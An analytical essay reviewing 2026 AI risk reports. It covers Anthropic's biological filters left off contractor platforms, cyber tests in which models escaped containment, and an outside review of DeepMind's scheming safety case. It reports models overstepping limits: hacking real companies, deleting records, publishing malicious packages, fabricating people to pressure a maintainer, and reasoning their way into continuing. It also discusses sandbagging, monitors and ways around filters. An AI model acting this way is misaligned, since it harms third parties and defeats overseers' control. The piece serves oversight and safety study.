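An argument that overall risk is low because each threat on a list is small assumes that the list leaves out nothing important. In its March review, METR examined this assumption separately and agreed that low risk on each of Anthropic's eight routes to sabotage would mean low sabotage risk overall. By August, Anthropic had made the assumption Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is better than leaving it implicit. Anthropic gave it about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1, on covert capabilities.

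Missing threats can matter more than the listed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of eight listed routes carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total of 8 in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that the developer has overlooked a route with a risk of 1 in 50, it adds 10 in 10,000 to the expected risk. More work on the eight listed routes would not reduce the added risk.

METR's reviews give some evidence of how likely such omissions are. In March, METR found that Anthropic had ignored sources of misalignment other than reinforcement learning and had left out the claim about other developers' use of Claude. In May, it found that the section on automated R&D overlooked the danger of a large acceleration in AI research before AI could do all of the work. That omission proved important, since Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in the August report, and by November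 METR was asking whether Anthropic had already passed its early warning threshold through partial automation. A single reviewer found all of these omissions in two fairly narrow reviews. A reviewer of the weapons sections might have found more, or might have found that Anthropic had covered the subject well.

Anthropic also leaves some threats out deliberately. It said in February that it was concentrating on a few especially important catastrophic risks, though it considered other risks important too. This is a reasonable way to keep a report readable, but it leaves reviewers with at least two lists to check. METR agreed in March that the eight routes were enough for sabotage, but that agreement doesn't cover whether four dangers were enough for the February report's conclusion about the company as a whole.

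For the August misalignment section, Anthropic included Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model can read the whole document quickly and may well notice a gap, but it is a poor choice as the only checker of Claim 7. The section is about whether Anthropic's models have dangerous aims that Anthropic does not know about, and a model with such aims would have a reason not to report a route the company had missed.

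A reviewer can't prove that a list of threats is complete, but can judge whether a developer was right to leave out the threats it considered and rejected, if the developer names them. Anthropic put its criteria for choosing threats in an appendix to the February report, so an outsider could apply the same criteria to other threats and see whether any belonged on the list. This would take knowledge of many fields, but most of the work would not require access to Anthropic's models or private data.

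## Biological weapons filters that did not run on contractor traffic

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed eight ways that someone might get sustained help from Claude with a known biological weapon, and redacted one of them. The seven public ones include finding a way past the filters, buying a bypass on the black market and stealing the model. They do not include taking a job with one of the outside firms that supply people to rate Claude's answers, which Anthropic acknowledged in August would probably have worked. For eleven months, its biological weapons filters had not run on the platforms those people used. METR's reviews covered other sections of both reports.

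### An internal setting on a contractor platform

On a human-feedback platform, people write to a model and rate or compare its answers, and the developer uses their judgements to train later versions. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms between May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these filters, and April 2026. They generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 per person, or about eight a day. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

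The cause was a flag, a setting attached to requests, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". If the flag had turned off only the blocking, the filters would still have produced alerts, and somebody might have asked why a contractor was getting answers to dangerous questions. Instead, Anthropic could find those conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

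Leaving the filters off is easier to defend for employees, whom the company has vetted itself. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic later wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer. Red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of the job, so the attacker's requests would not have looked odd.

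Claude's training to refuse harmful requests was a weak substitute for the filters. Anthropic had written in February that widely known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) defeat the refusals of most current models. Without filters, the company expected attackers to get persistent guidance relatively easily.

It is uncertain how much that guidance would help. In one Anthropic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. All of them made critical errors, and the ratio of about 2.5 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stricter protection. Anthropic applied the stricter protection anyway because it could not rule out the need for it. It did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February,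 and said it was still significantly uncertain about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors.

### What Anthropic had said about coverage

In a safeguards report from May 2025, Anthropic said it let some users use models without the filters. It vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. According to the February report, the filters "monitor model inputs and outputs in real time", and Anthropic exempts users who need an exemption for legitimate business. The table compares the exemptions Anthropic listed with the group it found later.

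| People using models without the filters | Number | Who screened them | In the February report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at a major life sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic | Yes |
| Users of Claude Gov on classified US networks | No fixed limit | The US government, through security clearances | Yes |
| Other exempt users | A few hundred | Anthropic | Yes |
| Contractors on human-feedback platforms | About 50,000 | Outside vendors | No |

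A reader who added up the exemptions, excluding the government product, would have counted fewer than 11,000 people. The true figure was more than five times that. Anthropic redacted parts of this section for public safety, but the redactions probably don't hide the missing group, since Anthropic wrote in August that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

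In November 2025, halfway through the gap, Anthropic tightened the exemptions it knew about. It stopped exempting entire large organisations and began granting access only to employees who could show they needed it. The contractors had never needed to request an exemption, so this process did not cover them.

Anthropic also tested some of the filters' coverage. It regularly sent identical sets of prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checked that the filters blocked the same content on all three. It also periodically inventoried its deployed models and asked whether its protections still held on each "surface", meaning each route by which people reach the models. Anthropic therefore checked that the filters ran on at least three routes, but apparently no one checked whether those were all the routes that mattered. On the contractor platforms, a single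 prompt that the filters should have blocked would have exposed the problem, because the filters ran on none of that traffic.

The wording of the standard may have made the omission easier. Anthropic concluded in February that neither its "product surfaces" nor the theft of model weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. A platform for collecting training data is not obviously a product, so an employee who checked every product could have left it out.

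Anthropic had said it would treat a filter outage that let harmful answers through as somewhat like a period when the public had access to a highly effective universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of dangerous questions), though worse. It expected outages to be rare, and had earlier estimated that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. On the contractor platforms, the equivalent of an outage lasted eleven months. An alarm for broken filters might not have helped, because a setting, not a fault, had turned them off.

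### Getting through a filter and going around it

Most of the outside work on Anthropic's filters concerned their robustness, meaning the share of dangerous attempts they stop where they run, rather than their coverage. In its bug bounty, for example, participants sign a nondisclosure agreement and get free access to a version of the model set aside for the programme, where Anthropic can watch their attempts and train on them. They may use it only to try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions that Anthropic supplies, all of which the filters would normally block. Anthropic grades the answers automatically and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for narrower ones.

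This is a sensible way to measure robustness. More than 100 people a month took part on average, and fixed questions make their results comparable. Anthropic generally ran a separate bounty on the new version before making a significant change to the filters. But the exercise assumed full coverage, because Anthropic gave participants a version of the model on which the filters ran. Another hundred participants would have found more jailbreaks, but they could not have discovered that the filters were not running on the contractor platforms.

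Outside red teams also reported jailbreaks to Anthropic, and thezvi concluded from the August report that one of them, the UK's AISI, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. But even a skilled attacker could not have found the gap in contractor traffic from an ordinary account, because the filters ran there. Finding it required a contractor's login or a view of Anthropic's internal settings, and Anthropic names no outsider it had asked to examine either in the public text of the February report.

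A filter's robustness can do little to compensate for a gap in its coverage. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous attempts where it runs, and runs on 99.9% of traffic. It stops 98.9% of attempts (0.99 × 0.999) if they fall at random across all traffic, but none if someone makes every attempt through the uncovered channel.

Real attackers fall somewhere between being spread at random across all traffic and all using the uncovered channel. If q is the share of attempts made by people who have found the uncovered channel and use it, the filter stops (1 − q) × 99% of attempts, regardless of the channel's share of total traffic. The right-hand column below uses a q of one in ten, an invented figure that is probably too high because people must get hired to reach the channel.

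| Filter | Stopped if attempts are random | Stopped if one attempt in ten uses any gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 99%, runs on 99.9% of traffic | 98.9% | 89.1% |
| Stops 99.9%, runs on 99.9% of traffic | 99.8% | 89.9% |
| Stops 99%, runs on all traffic | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Making the filter ten times less likely to fail adds less than one percentage point in either column. Closing the gap adds almost ten points in the right-hand column but only 0.1 in the middle one. A developer that tracked the average over all its traffic would therefore see little reason to look for the gap, even if it knew coverage was slightly incomplete.

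Measuring coverage requires different evidence from the kind that attacks provide. One method is to count the requests that reached the models and those that the filters assessed, then explain any difference. The first count has to come from upstream of the filters. The flag had kept the contractors' traffic out of the filters' own logs, so a reviewer who worked only from those logs might have found a decision beside every request and concluded that coverage was complete.

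Anthropic also had slower, more accurate classifiers that looked for jailbreaks after they had happened. By February it had given this work lower priority, saying the results were not actionable enough. More investment there would not necessarily have exposed the gap, because the same flag kept the traffic from being reviewed.

### The search through old transcripts

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent through the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. They came from three groups:

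- Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, produced 757.
- Deliberate red-teaming exercises produced 378.
- The remaining 62 came from neither.

Staff read those 62 and 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming exercises. They saw no clear case of worrying misuse, although a handful of the conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

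The search is good evidence against the most obvious kind of misuse, in which a contractor who has no reason to discuss weapons openly asks for help with one. It covered all the traffic instead of a sample, and people read every flagged conversation that lacked an innocent explanation. It is weaker evidence against misuse by someone hired as a red-teamer, the route Anthropic mentioned in its footnote. That person's transcripts would probably be among the 378, of which staff read 30. If only one of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had a 92% chance of missing it. Even if 34 had been malicious, the sample would have missed them all about one time in twenty. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

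Someone could also have avoided mentioning weapons or related topics, asked about seemingly harmless subjects instead, and put the answers together. In February, Anthropic listed this tactic among its eight threats. It considered success unlikely because it had designed the filters to limit such tactics, but they gave no protection where they did not run. Sonnet 5 may have caught some of these conversations, depending on its accuracy as a detector, but the number it flagged does not show how many it missed.

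The short conversations are reassuring if Anthropic is right that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A contractor could have spread those queries over many short conversations, since the average person on the platforms had thousands of exchanges. But this would have been slow, and each conversation would have given Sonnet 5 another chance to detect the attempt.

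thezvi doubts the underlying assumption. An attacker may be stuck on one particular step, he argues, and a single conversation might be enough to get past it. Anthropic had admitted in February that it could not be confident on this point, and said that if short interactions did turn out to help, the filters would still reduce the risk because they aimed to block brief requests too. On the contractor platforms that fallback was missing, so the argument from short conversations has to stand there without it.

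Perhaps the strongest reason to think nobody exploited the gap is that few people who wanted a biological weapon would have known to look for it. No one had announced to contractors that the filters were off, and an outsider would have had to get hired on the guess that they were. But another incident on the same platforms suggests that some contractors were willing to look for weaknesses. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few people at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They had used it for several weeks to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two of those weeks, the models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without blocking filters for biology.

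Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. thezvi agreed that use for biological weapons was unlikely and worried more that the contractors had been collecting answers to train another model. But Anthropic learned of the breach from a tip. Its February plan for catching stolen keys relied on searching for leaks and black-market sales, with particular attention to organisations that held exemptions, but people who keep a key for their own use have no reason to advertise it.

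### A lower grade for February

Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, calls this "a quiet retroactive downgrade". Most press coverage led instead with the higher rating for misalignment.

Anthropic raised the rating, despite saying that the gap very probably did no harm, because the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The search could show what had happened on one set of platforms, but it could not restore Anthropic's confidence in its list of routes, on which the February rating had depended. thezvi thought this was the right worry. He was struck less by the mistake than by how long it had lasted and how many people it had affected, and said that if someone told him they had beaten Anthropic's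 filters, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than through them.

Anthropic attaches no probabilities to "very low" and "low", so the new label doesn't show how much the estimate moved. Anthropic also uses "low" for the period after April, when the known gap was closed. That is reasonable if the remaining concern is about gaps nobody has found, but a future reader won't be able to tell from the rating alone whether Anthropic has looked for them.

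The immediate repair was to stop contractor traffic from bypassing the filters. A more general safeguard would make it hard to apply an internal setting in the wrong place. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, that it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Those controls were a response to different incidents and apply to Anthropic's own staff, so they would not necessarily have caught a flag on a vendor's platform. But the errors are similar, and the same approach could work for both. If the system had refused external requests that carried the internal flag, the vendor's platform would have failed on the first day and revealed the mistake.

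Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. When Constantin wrote about them the day after the report came out, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI had stated that its biological filters covered all production traffic for two GPT-5 models, but it would still need to be established whether conversations with contractors count as production.

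## Cyber tests that reached the open internet

Anthropic left its biological filters off the contractor platforms by mistake, but it turns off its cyber safeguards on purpose when it measures how well a model can hack, because they would hide the skill it wants to measure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." At least four exercises failed to meet that condition in 2026.

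All four were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve secret information, called the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in environments built by Irregular, which also tests OpenAI's models. The models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

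| Model | Runs | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | No, though it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | No |
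| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Each of the seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had time to intervene. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions. But the two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

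### Who was supposed to keep the tests sealed

Containment was an interface assumption, because Anthropic could justify removing the safeguards only on the basis that the environment was supposed to be sealed, and another company had built the environment. The table separates the jobs involved, and its third column is partly inference from what each group left undone.

| Group | Its job | What it took as given | A check it could have made |
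|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Build the environments and help run the tests | Its machines had no route to the internet | Test every network path before the first run |
| Anthropic's testing staff | Write the prompts and run the models without the usual safeguards | Irregular's environment matched the prompt | Test the paths too, and monitor the runs live |
| People who used the results | Judge what the model could do and which safeguards it needed | The runs had stayed inside the exercise | Read more of the transcripts or network logs |

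All three groups assumed the tests were contained. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection. It describes the cause both as a misconfiguration and as a misunderstanding between the two companies, and doesn't say which of them should have closed the connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), which the outlet corrected to mention the misunderstanding, reported that Irregular was also investigating. Irregular was more clearly responsible for the fictional company name, which it had chosen and which turned out to match a real website.

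Before the first run, someone could have tried to load a public web page from inside each environment. This would have taken minutes and probably exposed the fault. The prompt may have made the check seem unnecessary, because it stated as fact that there was no internet connection. Anthropic had attested to containment, in the sense used earlier for AI developers, but to its own models.

The omission occurred even though Anthropic was increasing its work on security. Starting in April, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it was expanding its monitoring of internal AI agents. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

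A leak to the internet can also make a test score misleading. In several runs, the model could not reach its intended target and went looking elsewhere, so a failure to find the flag might reflect a broken exercise rather than a lack of skill. A model with a connection could also score too high by looking up help that the exercise was designed to exclude. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told these cases apart from ordinary failures and successes.

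### Two searches of old transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, Anthropic began a review on 23 July to look for leaks. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access.

Those three incidents involved only six runs, so reviewing a sample of transcripts was a weak safeguard. A random sample of one transcript in a hundred would have had a 94% chance of missing all six, and a sample of one in ten would still have had a 53% chance. Sampling could have worked better for finding the open connection itself, which may have left traces in many more runs, but only if a reviewer was looking for it.

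The July review also depended on a complete list of the runs that might have had access. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the search missed a set that included the January incident involving Opus 4.6. Its staff found the missing set in August while assembling material to share with METR. METR had not yet examined anything, but having to hand over the evidence had made Anthropic look at it again, much as METR's question about training pressure had done a year earlier.

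Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. The wider search covered everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subsidiary agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

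This search provides much better evidence than the first because it did not depend on anyone's prior belief about which tests had a connection. It could still have missed incidents. Finding the four known ones again is a useful but small check on the method, since a search that caught only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four also had a lot in common, so a different kind of leak might have been harder to detect. The result also does not rule out less serious cases. In a separate review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

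### A test with the internet switched on

The UK's AISI ran into similar trouble, though it had deliberately given the models it tested internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July. AISI wanted the models to be able to download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also turned off the developers' cyber filters. It kept the models away from its other internal systems, and none of them tried to break through that barrier.

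In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

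The percentages are rough, partly because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Evaluators normally treat each run as a fresh attempt, but they could not safely assume that here because the agents had access to the open internet.

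AISI had considered the risk of giving models internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier generations, but by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It did not examine the assumption that a model with internet access would use it only for the task. AISI had not told the models to stay away from outsiders, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

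Errors in the exercise made the behaviour worse. In some runs, AISI's prompt wrongly led the model to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Several of Anthropic's runs had gone wrong in a similar way when the model could not reach its target. The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

AISI discovered its problem far sooner than Anthropic did. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and ended every run within an hour. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the one in January for about seven. People who believe that a machine has no outside connection have little reason to watch for traffic leaving it. But AISI was somewhat lucky, because its alarm came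 from general security monitoring, which might have missed less conspicuous traffic.

AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests. AISI doesn't say whether either company had advised it to stop testing too. At the time, Anthropic was still working out what had happened, and it didn't notify even Irregular until 27 July.

### OpenAI's two incidents

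According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI said on 4 August that Irregular had uncovered a case in which OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access and compromised a real website with the same name as the exercise's invented company. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company after a similar coincidence of names, also in an environment from Irregular.

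Developers have good reason to share specialist testers, who can build more varied exercises than a single company could. But a mistake by one supplier can then affect several developers, and each may assume that the supplier has checked its own work or that another customer would have noticed any mistake.

In July, OpenAI disclosed an incident from its internal tests. According to its technical report, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. One of the models was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. Axios reported that the agent went to one outside system because that system held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

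OpenAI had isolated the test environment, but the models got around the isolation through a previously unknown flaw. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment would not have revealed the flaw, because the controls would have blocked the attempt. A developer can use that simple test to rule out an open connection, but to guard against unknown flaws it needs people or models to attack the barrier, and a second barrier in case the first fails.

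### From an operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as a fair indication of what they believed. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

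By September Anthropic had changed its view on both points, after rerunning the models from various moments in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The internal research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

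Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It already had a separate reason to be cautious about Mythos 5's reasoning, because it had accidentally exposed some of that reasoning to graders during training.

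AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion by recreating their own test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in other developers' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, evaluators could excuse almost anything a model did in a test if it habitually called its surroundings fake.

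The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. The increase seems justified. None of the incidents came close to catastrophe, but they were more severe than anything Anthropic had described in its system cards, and Anthropic had no warning of them from its pre-release testing.

The "low" rating may not take full account of what Anthropic learned, because the company published it before its September assessment. In that assessment, Anthropic wrote that biased reasoning and recklessness were known problems, but that the incidents had changed its view of how severe their consequences could be. That change bears directly on one of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The rating might still be justified, since Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary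 use and has added safeguards, but the company will need to make that argument in its next risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues could not settle this in METR's October review because they worked only from the text of the August report.

### New rules for testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them by the end of August, after asking every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says that it follows the same practices internally:

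- Run tests by default in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model. Verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model under test look for ways out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

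Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and leaves the connection open. A description would then be false, and a model that notices may doubt the rest of what it has been told.

The first practice matters most for faults like the one Irregular and Anthropic missed. Asking the model to escape is a better defence against flaws like the one OpenAI's models found. Anthropic wants testers to do this without internet access, so the exercise might not reveal that the real test has a connection. Anthropic does not say who should verify the configuration, but its rules are addressed to testing organisations, which suggests that each will check its own environment. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its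 suppliers. It would be safer for its own staff to test the connection as well, since both companies relied on the configuration and neither had tested it adequately.

The rules don't cover partners who use Mythos 5 for purposes other than evaluation, though these partners also use it without cyber safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing practices for them.

Live monitoring should help if containment fails again. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Separate monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic also found that the cyber filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Testers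 remove safeguards of this kind to measure a model's skill, so the live monitors have to provide some of the same protection without interfering with the test.

Newer models still need these defences, though perhaps less often. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure implies for real systems.

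AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests and now requires a justification for it. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each exercise can be solved. In October, AISI (2026) set out the principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This removes the assumption that failed in July, but safety then depends more on the environment, which someone must check each time the models improve.

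METR is the outsider best placed to establish what went wrong between Anthropic and Irregular. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, covers all four incidents and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR appears not to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. AISI also intended to commission a review from METR, and in August the two were still working out what it would cover.

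## An outside review of Google DeepMind's whole argument about scheming

METR reviewed Anthropic's 2026 risk reports a section at a time, in one case with a great deal of internal data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) instead examines every step of a safety case published by Google DeepMind, but draws only on public documents and a short clarification from the company.

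Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind set out the safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while deceiving the people who oversee it. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to do severe harm even if it had such aims. It did not try to show that the model had none, which would be very hard to prove. The reviewers thought this choice was sensible, and praised DeepMind for releasing its tests and admitting some of the argument's weaknesses.

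### From test scores to a safety claim

The argument is about two abilities. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which people are running it. Stealth is its ability to get round oversight unnoticed. As Barrett and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary company oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and AI models will get oversight at least as good. A misaligned model would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans.
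2. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on tests of stealth, and failed tests of situational awareness.
4. The tests are a fair stand-in for the real abilities, so the model lacks at least one of the two.
5. The model therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind claimed that a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that its model lacked at least one of them. If both claims are true, it follows that the model cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind therefore had to show only that one ability was missing, but this is enough only if the first claim is true. If either ability were enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both, and strong evidence about one could not make up for doubts about the other.

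DeepMind wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can close tickets faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes its own configuration.

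Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for a later model, which solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. Google considered this broadly similar to the performance of the Gemini 2.5 models. It gave nearly all the models 50 attempts. A model that fails all 50 attempts at a test could still have a true success rate of almost 6%, since 0.942^50 is about 0.05.

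DeepMind acknowledged several ways the argument might fail. A model might act too fast for its overseers, or write code they could not follow. To save money, a company might watch its models less closely than its staff. The tests might be too hard or too specific, the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, and the model might have underperformed on purpose. DeepMind called these problems important but expected the safety case to hold for the near future.

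### How Assurance 2.0 works

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021 for writing and examining safety cases. Bloomfield was also one of the reviewers. The method makes four main demands:

- The writers state every claim explicitly, including which system and setting it covers.
- They justify every step. If three smaller claims are supposed to establish a larger one, someone has to argue that the three are enough. A test result also needs an argument for why it supports the claim beside it.
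- Writers and reviewers search for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim or step might be false. The writers must answer each one or change the claim.
- If any doubts remain, the writers estimate the risk that each one carries and explain why it is acceptable.

The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The standard is demanding, but it prevents developers from treating a serious weakness as resolved just because they have listed it.

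The method also has the reviewer weigh a test result E as evidence for a claim C by comparing P(E | C), the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, with P(E | ¬C), the chance if it is false. Suppose a model fails a long test of strategic rule-breaking. It may lack stealth, but a stealthy model that planned badly would probably fail too, so the two chances are close and the result is weak evidence about stealth. Barrett and colleagues gave verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work found doing the exercise useful, but not its output.

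### The claim about human oversight

DeepMind's claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" is a good one to test with the method, because the required level of stealth depends on it.

The claim has two undefined terms. DeepMind did not say what default oversight consists of, for example who reviews a model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. It also did not define severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

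DeepMind labelled its support for the claim "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. To apply this to AI, DeepMind also had to assume that companies will oversee models at least as closely as they oversee people, and that models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

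The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone being especially stealthy.

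These examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate deception. A saboteur could submit a similar update and pass it off as a mistake, so CrowdStrike still counts against the claim. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid his positions. That would have been a better main example because the deception was deliberate.

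AI also differs from human staff in ways that could weaken oversight. Many copies of a model can make the same error at once, and together they can produce more work than people can check. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. If models help write the monitors and logs later used to oversee other models, a misaligned model could sabotage that oversight.

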